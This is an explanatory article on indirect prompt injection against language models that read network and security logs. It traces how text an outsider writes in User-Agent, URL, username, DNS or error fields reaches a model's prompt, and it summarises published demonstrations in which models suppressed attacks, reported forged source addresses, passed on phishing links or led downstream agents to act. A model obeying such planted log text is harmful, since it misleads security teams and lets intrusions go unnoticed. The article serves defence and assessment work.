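# Adversarial prompting against language models that analyse network logs

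## Language models in security operations and the logs they read

Security teams use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to read the records that computers keep of network activity. Outsiders write part of these records, because every request that reaches a web server leaves some of the sender's wording in the server's log. An attacker can include a sentence meant for the model in a request, which may lead the model to classify an intrusion as harmless, disclose confidential data or misuse its tools. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and logs are an unusually convenient place for it.

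### The SOC, the SIEM and the log record

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Some organisations run their own and others buy the service from a specialist firm. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the usual division of labour. Tier 1 analysts do the first sorting of alerts, called triage. Tier 2 analysts investigate the incidents that remain after triage, and Tier 3 analysts search for intruders and do forensic work.

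The team's main software is the SIEM (security information and event management), which collects, stores and searches logs from many systems. A log is a machine's running record of events. An event that matches a detection rule raises an alert. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where the SIEM takes in network monitoring data, system logs, Linux audit logs, lists of known bad addresses and the output of honeypots (decoy machines meant to attract attackers).

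A single record is usually short. When somebody looks up an organisation's opening hours, its web server might write this line:

```
203.0.113.24 - - [05/Oct/2026:09:14:32 +0000] "GET /opening-hours HTTP/1.1" 200 5120 "https://www.example.org/" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64)"
```

From left to right, the fields are the visitor's network address; two dashes where an identity and a username would appear if the visitor had logged in; the time; the request (the method, the page and the protocol version); a status code (200 means success); the size of the reply in bytes; the page the visitor came from; and the User-Agent, the browser's description of itself. The server generated the time, the status code and the size. It copied the requested page, the previous page and the User-Agent from what the visitor's software sent, and could not verify them. A field whose content an outsider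 chooses is called an attacker-controlled field.

### Too many alerts

The SOC in Illinois had nine members. Between April 2018 and July 2022, its network monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day, and Yang and colleagues could link only about 0.01% of them to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the organisation had a legitimate reason for the activity, such as an old system that still needs an outdated version of Java. The data come from one research facility with a deliberately open network, so the proportions may be quite different at a bank. The count also excludes alerts from individual machines, so it is a lower bound even for this SOC.

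Benign triggers, which are true alarms with an innocent explanation, matter because no detection rule can resolve them. Explaining one requires someone who knows the organisation. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found through interviews with practitioners that most alarms analysts perceive as false are benign triggers.

Better detectors help less than expected because attacks are rare, a problem that Ndichu and colleagues trace to Axelsson's work on the base-rate fallacy. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and one event in 10,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 events, the detector flags about 10 attacks and 1,000 harmless events, so about 99 of every 100 alerts are false. Analysts faced with this many false alerts switch off whole classes of alert or skim by severity score, so capable attackers can go unnoticed.

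Security teams tried to automate alert handling well before language models. *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington) distinguishes the scripts of the 2000s, the fixed "playbooks" of roughly 2015 to 2023, and the language-model agents that followed. A playbook runs a set sequence of steps and breaks when an attack departs from the expected path, but analysts' work constantly departs from any set sequence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes fourteen months in a university SOC, where two doctoral students worked regular shifts as Tier 1 analysts. To handle an ordinary alert, an analyst checked the reputation of an outside address, searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it, looked up which device held that internal address at the time, and then found the device's owner. Each system had its own interface and query language. Analysts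 spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of it making judgements. Software that can read any of these formats, decide what to look up next and draft the report is an obvious candidate for this work.

### Four jobs, and how far each is in use

The term log analyser covers any system in which a language model reads security or network logs and produces a verdict, a summary, advice or an action, listed here from least to most consequential.

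- **Labelling an event.** The model marks one record or alert as, say, benign, suspicious or malicious. An analyst who opens the record can still see that the label is wrong.
- **Summarising a batch.** The model condenses many records into a paragraph. The reader of the paragraph cannot see what the model left out.
- **Recommending a response.** The model proposes what to do, which may be nothing. A bad recommendation sends a person to do the wrong thing, or sends nobody.
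- **Acting through tools.** The model becomes an agent: it can call tools, for example to query logs, isolate a machine or change a firewall rule. Unless the designers put a check in between, its mistakes take effect at once.

This ordering follows what a single mistake can cost. It need not match how easily an attacker can bring the mistake about.

The available evidence suggests that security analysts use language models less as the consequences grow. The earliest detailed record comes from eSentire, a firm that runs security monitoring for other companies. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Analysts mostly asked the model to interpret technical data, such as an unfamiliar command, or to polish their writing. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analysed the data and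 reported in its *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) that only 4% of requests asked for a direct answer to a question such as "is this malicious?". The model had no connection to the firm's internal systems, but attacker-written text could still reach it when an analyst pasted in a suspicious command to have it explained.

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, found a similar gradient in 892 posts on cybersecurity forums from December 2022 to September 2025. Posters most often described language models as decision support, less often as part of a triage process that includes a human, and rarely as systems with full control over a response. Nobody can verify who the posters are, and the researchers suspect that Reddit users know more about new tools than the average practitioner.

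*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Language models were already writing reports in production, and one engineer's team went from testing them for this to relying on them during the study. About half of the interviewees could imagine a model that detects anomalies in logs by itself, but none described one in operation. An analyst who had tried using models for triage found them too generic for customers' particular systems. The main exception was a company with more than 150,000 employees, whose security chief reported a working application that automates parts of incident response. His example was the "impossible traveller" alert, which fires when one account logs in from distant places within an implausibly short time. Triaging such an alert is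 closer to labelling it than to acting on it, so it is hard to tell from this example how much the application does unaided.

The university SOC provides the best evidence on how a model that labels and recommends is used in live work. Banstola and colleagues built an agent that reads a ticket, queries the SIEM and other sources, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. All its tools are read-only. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused at least some of its text on 91% of the tickets, kept its verdict on 67% and kept its recommendation on 69%.

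The corrections ran almost entirely one way, so those last two figures may reflect less healthy scepticism than they appear to. Analysts lowered verdicts from "malicious" or "uncertain" far more often than they raised them, and they never added an action the agent had not proposed. The published counts imply that they overturned none of the 38 drafts that called an alert benign. All 38 may have been right, but the study cannot show this because it had no independent check on accuracy. It also did not test attacks. The human reviewer is the last obstacle for an attacker who wants a "benign" verdict, and these numbers give no evidence that the reviewer would catch a false one.

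Evidence about agents that make changes to systems is much weaker. According to Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production*, a trade-press account of a survey on network and IT operations, some deployments already let models make changes to live infrastructure, but the article gives no number. Nath and colleagues name Microsoft and CrowdStrike among the vendors now selling autonomous products for SOCs, but Banstola and colleagues found little documentation beyond marketing material on how such assistants operate. Agents that act on systems seem to exist in security and related operations, but it is unclear how common they are.

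### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

A prompt is the text a language model receives before it produces an answer. The developer usually supplies one part, the system prompt, which sets out the model's role, task and output format. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. A SOC's logs far exceed this limit. One security chief told Thurner and colleagues that his organisation generates millions of logs daily. Log analysers therefore need retrieval, the step that selects which stored records to include in the prompt. The final prompt contains the system prompt, the analyst's question and the retrieved records, one after another, as text.

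Prompt injection works because models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should examine. In direct prompt injection, a person with access to the model types in instructions that conflict with the developer's. Indirect prompt injection does not require this access, because the attacker places instructions in data that the model will later read. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form in 2023. Addington credits them with the concept and gives email bodies and log files as examples of where the instructions can appear.

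Most of the research that followed dealt with web pages and documents. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) argue that logs deserve separate treatment and call the variant "log-substrate prompt injection". The attacker places the injected text in a field such as the User-Agent, next to the evidence of the attack it is meant to excuse. The text might be written to look like a note from an administrator who has already approved the activity.

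Practitioners know about prompt injection in general terms. Thurner and colleagues left it off the list of risks they showed to interviewees, but the interviewees kept raising it. One engineer rated the danger as high for models that the public can reach and lower for private ones. That distinction makes sense for direct injection but is less reassuring for a log analyser, because a private model that reads a public web server's logs takes in text from anyone who can visit the site.

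### The attacker and the attacker's aims

The relevant attacker is an outsider who can send traffic to an organisation's public services but can do little else. Pandey and Bhujang specify that this attacker has no credentials, cannot access the internal network and cannot alter logs once the defender has stored them. The attacker knows or guesses that a language model reads the logs at some stage but cannot see the prompt.

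This is close to the weakest attacker worth considering. An attack that works under these limits would presumably also work for a stronger attacker, but a defence that holds under them may still fail against somebody who has stolen a password. Some researchers assume more. Addington, for example, assumes that the attacker is already inside the network and that the agent has privileged access to the firewall, so his results are for a harder problem and are not directly comparable with those for an outsider.

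Such an attacker may want a wrong verdict, usually through suppression, where the model labels malicious activity harmless or leaves it out of a summary. Any log analyser is exposed to this, even one without tools, because a misleading summary can delay the people who would have contained the intrusion. The attacker may also want data from the model's context window, which can hold internal addresses, usernames and other customers' records, but an outsider who cannot see the model's output also needs a channel to carry the data out. The third aim is a harmful action, which requires either an agent with tools or a person who follows the model's advice. Such an action can look like ordinary defence. Addington includes test cases in which forged logs implicate the organisation's own machines, so an agent trying to contain a threat might cut off something the organisation depends on.

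### Why logs are different

Pandey and Bhujang point out that an attacker can deliver instructions through logs without extra effort, because the purpose of a log is to record what outsiders send. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page, by contrast, has to hope that the right person's assistant opens the page. The request that probes a website for a weakness can also carry injected text that explains the probe away, and the defender's own equipment stores both.

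Defenders cannot simply stop a web server from recording suspicious requests, because that would discard the evidence the SOC exists to examine. By comparison, a company loses fairly little by blocking suspicious emails or restricting its assistant to approved websites. The volume of logs gives some protection, since a record that is never retrieved cannot influence the model. But a log analyser built for triage starts from alerts, and an attacker who wants the model to read a particular record can make the request suspicious enough to trigger one.

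## How an attacker's text travels from a network request into the model's prompt

An attacker's text can influence a log analyser only after a server records it, the SIEM stores it and the retrieval step selects it. An assessment should start by mapping every path from outside input to the model's prompt, so that defenders don't overlook one. In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* (September 2025), the security consultant Tom Neaves recommends drawing this map on paper, with every input and output and the data flows between them.

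### An example request

Suppose an outsider tests whether an organisation's website will hand over a file that it should keep private. The request asks the site's download page for the server's list of user accounts, and the attacker has added a sentence to the User-Agent. The server writes the following record, in which [INJECTED TEXT] stands for the attacker's sentence:

```
198.51.100.7 - - [05/Oct/2026:09:21:07 +0000] "GET /download?file=../../etc/passwd HTTP/1.1" 200 1874 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 [INJECTED TEXT]"
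```

The request uses dots and slashes to reach a file outside the download folder, a technique known as directory traversal. The status code 200 and the reply of 1,874 bytes suggest that it worked. An accurate summary would report that an outsider has probably obtained the account list, and the attacker wants the log analyser to report something else.

### From the network to the log file

A firewall might block this request before it reaches the server, but the text may still end up in the logs, because firewalls also record what they block. Researchers from the security firm Tenet exploited this in work they presented in 2026 at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, they put injected text in the User-Agent of a request that Cloudflare's firewall refused, and an AI agent later read the text in the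 record of the refusal. Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that the firewall records such requests word for word.

If the request gets through, the server's configuration determines what goes into the log. Apache, a widely used web server, fills in a template for each request, and its documentation lists several standard ones. The "combined" template produces the line above. The "common" template leaves out the User-Agent, so it would drop the attacker's sentence. But it still records the requested address, where the attacker could have put the sentence instead.

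Apache also escapes special characters by replacing them with harmless codes. A line break inside a header becomes a backslash and the letter n, so an attacker cannot end the record early and forge a second one below it. This protects the log's layout but leaves ordinary letters unchanged, so an English sentence reaches the log file almost intact and keeps its meaning.

Truncating long values can give more protection, since a limit of 30 characters leaves little room for persuasion, but generous limits are common. LevelBlue points out that the HTTP standard sets no maximum length for the User-Agent, and web servers' own limits usually leave room for several paragraphs.

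Developers can also overlook a minor logging path. GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026) explains that OpenClaw, an AI assistant, used to record the User-Agent and one other header without any length limit when a connection closed early. Eye Security noticed the problem while the assistant was troubleshooting its own installation and had just read log files containing thousands of warnings, some of which included values sent by outside clients. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.13. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* quotes them as saying that the impact is limited if nobody feeds the logs to a model or other automation. A log line can thus be harmless for years and become a path for injected text once somebody connects a model to it, so a map of these paths needs updating whenever a new tool starts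 to read old logs.

### Parsing and storage

The SIEM then parses the line, splitting it into named fields such as source address, requested page and User-Agent. Depending on its configuration, it may shorten values, discard fields it does not recognise or keep the original line next to the parsed version. Precautions applied only to the parsed version, such as removing the User-Agent, do not protect the model if it also receives the original line.

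Little public evidence exists on how much injected text survives this stage. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a DEF CON 34 poster, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM, then tested whether text in each field reached the agents behind the SIEM and changed their behaviour. This is the right experiment, but the abstract doesn't list the fields or report any rates.

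A security team can test whether text from a request reaches the model's prompt in its own system by putting a harmless, unique word in each field, then searching for it in the log file, the SIEM and the finished prompt. The first place the word is missing shows which stage removes the text. A short word may survive where a long sentence would not, so the test should also include a value of realistic length.

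### Retrieval as a gate

Products differ in how they select records for the model, and some start from alerts. Elastic's *Attack Discovery* uses a language model to find connections between alerts. By default, it analyses up to 100 alerts from the last 24 hours, but users can change the number, period and filter. A detection rule would probably match the directory traversal in the example request, because the pattern is well known, and the request would then qualify for analysis.

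Some products let the analyst choose a record and ask for an explanation. Others use similarity search. The software converts the question and every record into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the records closest to the question. An attacker can make a record more likely to be selected by writing text that resembles what analysts usually ask about.

Retrieval can also leave out parts of a record. By default, Attack Discovery reads only fields that follow Elastic's standard naming scheme, and Elastic's *AI Assistant* documentation describes settings that exclude a field or disguise its value. Elastic presents these as privacy settings, but excluding a field also keeps any injected text in it away from the model, unless another field repeats that text. Disguising the value should have a similar effect. The model then also loses the evidence in that field. Elastic's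 documentation includes a sample list from 2024 in which the DNS name (the name a machine asked to look up) is set to be sent as plain text. This helps the model recognise a malicious domain, but it also lets through whatever an outsider wrote there.

*The blind sentinel*, by the Emerging Evaluations Project, measured how retrieval affects an attack. The project built a log summariser and ran it with five small open models. It hid injected text in a User-Agent string and asked for a summary of any directory traversal or authentication anomalies from the last 24 hours. The injected text was meant to make the summary tell the analyst to report the incident to the attacker's email address. Each batch contained 10, 50 or 100 logs, and the injected text appeared in a single entry, several repeated entries or one entry disguised with security vocabulary to match the analyst's question.

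The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%), but the success rate varied widely between conditions. The table gives the rate for each condition, averaged over the five models, with a note where the study reports that the poisoned entry always or never reached the model.

| Logs in the batch | Single entry | Repeated entries | Disguised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 13.6% (always retrieved) | 55.6% |
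| 50 | 0% (always retrieved) | 14.0% | 0% (never retrieved) |
| 100 | 0% (never retrieved) | 1.2% (always retrieved) | 0% (always retrieved) |

With 100 logs and a single malicious entry, the attack failed because retrieval never selected the entry, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have resisted it. With 50 logs, the models received the entry every time but did not follow it. The success rate was zero in both conditions, and distinguishing them requires a record of what retrieval delivered. The project didn't have such a record for its first round of testing, so it redesigned the experiment.

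Small batches of logs were by far the most dangerous, and they are common in practice. A small organisation may have few logs, and an analyst investigating one suspicious address narrows the search to a handful of records. Repeating the poisoned entry did not reliably help the attacker. In batches of 10, repetition cut the success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repeated text as noise.

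The attack success rate also varied by model, from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B, averaged over all nine conditions. The project warns against choosing a model on this basis, because a model that resists an attack may simply be poor at following instructions of any kind.

These percentages are weak evidence about real systems. The study is self-published, its models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading ones, and its system prompt did not warn the model about instructions inside logs. Retrieval also never selected the disguised entry from 50 logs but always selected it from 100, which is hard to explain by volume alone. Each condition may have reused the same set of logs, in which case hundreds of runs would amount to a single test of retrieval. The study is a convincing argument for measuring retrieval separately from the model's response, but defenders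 cannot use it to work out how many logs would keep a poisoned entry from being retrieved.

### The finished prompt

In the last step, software puts the selected records into the prompt. The summariser in *The blind sentinel* inserted the logs as plain text between a description of the model's role and the request for a summary, so the attacker's sentence appeared in the middle of the organisation's instructions.

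*The Trifecta* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes an attack that followed the full path from request to prompt in a commercial product, Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Tenable's researchers sent a request with injected text in the User-Agent header to a test service on Google Cloud, and Google's logging system stored the header. When the researchers, acting as the victim, asked Gemini Cloud Assist about the log entry, the raw entry went into the prompt, and the resulting summary included the attacker's message with a phishing link.

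The screen showed only a shortened version of the prompt, so a real victim would have had to expand a panel to see the injected text. An assessor should therefore capture the prompt exactly as the model receives it.

Tenable reported the problem in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it (Tenable, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, 2025). The fix stopped log summaries from displaying clickable links. This removes one harmful result, but Tenable's description does not suggest that the fix keeps a visitor's text out of the prompt.

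An attacker's text may also reach a second model through the first model's answer. SC Media reports that Tenet also sent a forged error to Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Sentry's own AI agent analysed the error and repeated the attacker's advice in its findings. A second agent accepted those findings, which carried the name of a trusted product, and acted on them. A complete map of the text's path therefore includes summaries, tickets and case notes that one model wrote and another may read.

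### Other fields an outsider can write

Pandey and Bhujang conclude that SOC assistants should treat raw log content as adversarial input. That is a sensible default, but deciding what to believe about an incident also requires knowing which fields an outsider writes. For common types of record, the table below separates those fields from the ones the logging system sets.

| Attacker-controlled field | Who can write it | Neighbouring fields the logging system sets | Limits on trusting those neighbours |
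|---|---|---|---|
| URL (requested address) | Anyone who can reach the web server | Time, status code, reply size, source address | Behind a proxy, the source address may come from a header the visitor sent |
| User-Agent | Anyone who can reach the web server | Same as for the URL | Same as for the URL; a username in the record may be false if the login failed |
| DNS name | Anyone who can make an internal machine look up a name, for example through a link in an email | Time, address of the machine that asked | An intermediate DNS server can hide the machine that asked first |
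| Attempted username | Anyone who can reach the login service, even without an account | Time, failure code, source address and port | Windows sometimes leaves the source address blank; the client may supply the workstation name |
| Request body (for example, a submitted form) | Anyone who can use the form or interface | Time, status code | Standard web logs omit the body, so these fields may be in a different record |
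| Error message | Anyone whose input causes an error | Time, error type, severity | Some services accept complete error records from outsiders |

The request body and the error message are easy to overlook because they reach the logs indirectly. A web server's standard log does not record what a visitor types into a form. But *LogJack* (2026), a study of injection through cloud logs, points out that when input causes an application to fail, the application typically includes that input in the error message. DNS names give the attacker less room because the protocol limits a full name to about 250 characters, but words joined by dots or hyphens remain readable. Wolf Solutions used a DNS name as one of several ways to deliver the injected text in a small, self-published test, which is weak evidence of how well the method works.

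The source address needs particular care because teams often block traffic based on it. A web server behind a proxy (an intermediary that passes requests on) receives the proxy's address instead of the visitor's. Administrators therefore often log the X-Forwarded-For header, in which the proxy passes on the original address, and a sample configuration in Teradata's *Apache Log Configuration* suggests doing so. Visitors can send this header too. If a visitor sends a false address and the proxy adds the real one after it, software that reads the first value records the false one. OpenClaw had this flaw, according to GitLab's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026). An assessor would have to check how the proxy and the server handle this header to know whether the address in the example record is reliable.

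When a Windows logon fails, the record contains the account name specified in the attempt, a failure code, the workstation name, and the source address and port, according to Microsoft's *4625(F): An account failed to log on*. The source address is sometimes missing, and Elastic's *Multiple Logon Failure from the same Source Address* states that its detection rule does not fire in that case.

Error-tracking services can be a harder problem, because websites often contain a token that lets a visitor's browser submit error reports. According to SC Media, Tenet found more than 2,700 exposed tokens for the monitoring service Datadog and nearly 2,400 exposed Sentry addresses that serve a similar purpose. Anyone with one of these tokens or addresses can submit an entire false record, which leaves few trustworthy fields to compare the message with.

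### Demonstrations on web, SSH and Windows records

The LevelBlue demonstrations show what can happen to the trustworthy fields once a model summarises them. Neaves, of the company's SpiderLabs research team, tested three kinds of record with three different models. Each system prompt described the model as a SOC assistant and included an instruction to summarise the logs.

For the web server, Neaves put injected text first in the User-Agent and then in the requested URL. Both summaries gave a false source address for the visitor. Neaves also put injected text in the username of a failed login over SSH, a protocol for controlling computers remotely. The summary reported a failed login by "root", again from a false source address.

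The Windows case went further, with injected text instructing the model to change both the workstation name and the source address so that the failed logon seemed to come from a computer in the payroll department. The model did so and advised the analyst to investigate the false address for signs of compromise. An attacker could use this to make the security team investigate an uninvolved machine while the real attack continues elsewhere.

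Neaves expected the Windows username to be too short for this, because the documentation he found gave a limit of 20 characters. He tried 120 characters in the username and 120 in the domain field, and Windows recorded all 240. He withheld the details in 2025 while he contacted Microsoft, and released them in January 2026 in LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*. Microsoft decided the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing. Defenders who rely on a field being short should measure how much text it accepts.

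LevelBlue does not name the models in these demonstrations, shows one response per case and gives no success rates, so nobody can tell how often the same text would fail. Each published example contains a single log record, and *The blind sentinel* suggests that small batches favour the attacker. The examples do show that plain text in an ordinary log field can change a model's account of an event.

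None of the four summaries reproduced the injected text, so the analyst would have seen a normal-looking username or web address next to a false source address. The logs still contained the correct addresses, which the operating system or web server had recorded. A program that copied the source address directly from the record into the report would have given the analyst the right one.

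## Architectural weaknesses that let log text act as instructions

Once a log record is in the prompt, the attacker's text still has to change what the model does. Six weaknesses make this possible. Some come from how language models read text and affect every log analyser built on one. The others come from the access, trust and storage that an organisation adds around the model, so they vary between systems.

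### One sequence for instructions and data

The model processes the finished prompt as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Special tokens called role markers show where the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output begins. Vendors rank these roles by authority. According to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), which summarises several vendors' documents, the developer's prompt has high authority, the user's message has medium authority, and tool outputs and retrieved documents have none. Logs reach the model as retrieved text or tool output, so under this ranking the model should never follow instructions in them.

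The model's arithmetic does not enforce this ranking. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, explain why. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a given token starts with the same numbers whether the developer or an outsider wrote it. The model then repeatedly updates the numbers at each position by mixing in information from earlier positions, an operation called attention. At the position where the model is about to write its verdict, the update has two parts:

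```
update = sum of (weight × content) over trusted tokens
       + sum of (weight × content) over untrusted tokens
```

Training can teach the model to put little weight on commands inside logs, but it cannot entirely eliminate the log text's influence on the output, because the model must use that text to analyse the logs.

Role markers and delimiters such as XML tags help the model guess where text came from, but they don't stop that text from affecting the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls them useful engineering practices that create no hard security boundary. In the simplest configuration that Pandey and Bhujang tested, role markers didn't even help the model tell the attacker's words from the analyst's, because the software pasted the logs into the user's message and both arrived under the same marker.

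Pant and colleagues also prove that training alone cannot guarantee complete protection in a model of this design, because training covers a finite number of phrasings and an attacker can always choose another. The proof gives little information about how often attacks succeed, since the same reasoning would apply to almost anything a model learns from examples. In the researchers' small experiment, both models refused all five attacks.

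### Authority judged from wording

Pant and colleagues also warn that an attacker can forge role markers. Plain-text tags are vulnerable to this, but software can insert the genuine markers itself and prevent outsiders from producing them. A harder problem is that models give too little weight to genuine markers.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether role markers determine how a model represents text. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them on identical passages of web text inside different role markers so that the probes could learn only the markers' effect. They then took 200 real conversations and put the users' messages inside the markers for tool output. If the markers had determined how the models represented the messages, the probes should have classified them as tool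 output. Across four models, the probes gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the messages were user text, and never more than 20% that they were tool output.

Stating who is speaking had a similar effect. The researchers hid one fixed command in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the surrounding text, which in some versions said that the command came from the user. The agent obeyed in 2% of attempts where the probes measured the least resemblance to user text, and in 70% where they measured the most. The four models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

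An attacker can do the equivalent in a log by writing in the User-Agent field that an administrator has approved the activity. Pandey and Bhujang found that such claims led a model to label attacks benign. They think the model still detected the attack but gave more weight to the claim. They examined only the model's outputs, so they could not confirm this directly.

Log text can mislead a model without containing any instruction, for example by falsely claiming that an activity was approved. A model trained to ignore every command in its data could still treat the claim as true and reach a wrong verdict, and defences that look only for commands will not detect the claim.

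### Records that share a context

A SOC wants the model to read log records together, because several failed logins matter more when a successful one follows from the same address. But this also lets one record change how the model interprets another.

Suppose the directory traversal request from the previous section is one of 20 records in the prompt. Another record, from an unremarkable visit, contains the claim that the organisation is running a security test this week. The model may then describe the traversal as part of the test, even though the traversal record contains no injected text and inspecting it alone would not reveal the injection.

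An attacker can also split the injected text across log entries. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this context stitching and report in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* that it worked in about three-quarters of attempts. It can evade a filter that checks one entry at a time, because only the model receives all the fragments together.

A security team that tests its log analyser on single records will not detect either problem. Pandey and Bhujang's model processed each log separately, so their results don't cover how one record influences another. Analysing every record alone would prevent such influence, but the model could no longer connect events, which is much of its value.

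### The confused deputy

An attack can do more damage when the log analyser can do things that the attacker cannot. Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The company had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

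The customer could change the billing file without having permission to do so. Hardy attributed this to the compiler holding authority from both the customer and the system, with no way to express which one it was using for a given request.

An outsider cannot search the SIEM or change a firewall rule, but a log-analysis agent with the right tools can. Those systems check the agent's credentials but not the source of the text that led to the request. The agents that *LogJack* tested read cloud logs and ran repair commands, so anyone who could write to the logs might have been able to run commands through the agents.

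Hardy pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when it was written. It became unsafe when the company gave the compiler the extra permission. A log summariser can become unsafe in the same way when somebody connects it to a firewall, even if the model and the prompt stay the same.

Checking for forbidden names didn't solve Tymshare's problem either. A rule that protected the billing file would miss the next sensitive file, and each added restriction broke programs that had legitimate reasons to write. A list of machines that an agent must never isolate would need similar upkeep.

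Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file. This works because a compiler can keep the customer's capabilities separate from its own. A language model cannot reliably separate an analyst's request from a sentence in a log, so ordinary code outside the model must track whose authority each action relies on.

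Karanjai and colleagues call log analysis an inherent confused deputy because trusted and untrusted text compete for the model's attention. Hardy's term "confused deputy" is more useful if it refers to the rights the model has beyond the attacker's. An organisation can reduce those rights by removing the model's tools and restricting what it reads. This limits leaks and harmful actions but does not stop instructions in the logs from changing the model's verdicts.

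### Trust in the model's output

An incorrect verdict does little harm until a person or another program relies on it. A ticketing system might close every case the model labels benign, and a dashboard might show only the summary. The attacker's claim then appears in the SOC's own format, and nothing shows that it came from a User-Agent string. Human reviewers may not catch the error. In the university SOC described earlier, analysts apparently overturned none of the agent's benign verdicts.

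The risk is greater when software executes what the model writes. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes applications that use a model to translate plain-language requests into SQL, the language programs use to query databases. In its example, the application runs the resulting command with access to every table, so an outsider who can influence the model can also reach the database.

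*Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) presents Sieve, a tool that shows a model sample lines from a log, has it write a program to answer the analyst's question, and runs that program over the whole log. Sieve's developers acknowledge that an attacker could craft a log line to influence the model. To limit this risk, they tell the model to use the samples only to learn the log's format, and they run the program in a sandbox, isolated from other systems.

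The developers also note that the analyst could already read any line that might influence the model, but an analyst uses such a tool to avoid reading the log line by line. The sandbox protects other systems from the program but does not make the program's answer correct. A program that skips the attacker's records could run safely and still report that nothing happened. The developers suggest generating the program several times and comparing the results, which could expose some of these errors.

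### Text that stays in storage

An attacker who plants instructions in a log doesn't have to be present when the model processes them, unlike one who types them into a chatbot. Karanjai and colleagues call this "passive prompt injection" because the text has no effect until somebody retrieves it. The injection can succeed on any later query that retrieves the record.

A stored sentence that rarely misleads the model can still be likely to do so at least once over many queries. If it misleads the model in 2% of the queries that retrieve it, and the queries are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 queries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real queries resemble each other, so the true figure could be quite different. The attacker may also need one particular query to go wrong, rather than any of the 50.

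The system that analyses a log may change while the log is in storage. An injected instruction that failed against last year's model may work against its replacement, or an agent with more powerful tools may read it. The organisation often cannot delete the record, because it is evidence.

Injected text can also persist in summaries and case notes that one model writes and another later reads. Willison (2025) quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on the general pattern: "Poisoned states generate poisoned outputs, which poison future states." Deleting the original log entry would not remove these copies.

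### The missing property

If the trusted fields stay the same, changing an attacker-controlled field should affect a secure log analyser's verdict only through the field's value as evidence. Current models cannot guarantee this.

To make this more exact, let *t* be everything trusted in the prompt, including the system prompt, the question and the fields the logging system sets. Let *a* be the content of an attacker-controlled field, and let V(*t*, *a*) be the probability the model assigns to each possible verdict. One way to measure the value of *a* as evidence is to ask how much more likely that content would be if the activity were malicious than if it were harmless:

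```
evidence(a) = P(a | malicious, t) / P(a | harmless, t)
```

If two values *a* and *a′* are equally strong evidence, then V(*t*, *a*) must equal V(*t*, *a′*). Nobody can calculate this ratio exactly for free text, but it gives designers and testers a standard to work towards. The table applies it to the directory traversal request, with which a visitor apparently obtained a server's account list.

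| Change to the record | Effect it should have on the verdict |
|---|---|
| The requested file becomes a public brochure | The verdict becomes harmless, because the visitor did something different |
| The User-Agent names another common browser | None |
| The User-Agent names a well-known attack tool | None, or more suspicious |
| The User-Agent gains a sentence claiming that an administrator approved the request | None, or more suspicious |

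An analyser that ignored attacker-controlled fields would handle the last three rows correctly but miss the attack in the first. The fields set by the server show only a successful reply of 1,874 bytes, which could be any small download. The proof of the attack is in the requested address, which the visitor wrote. The attacker can also put the injected text in that address, next to the traversal, so trusting only some attacker-controlled fields would not work either.

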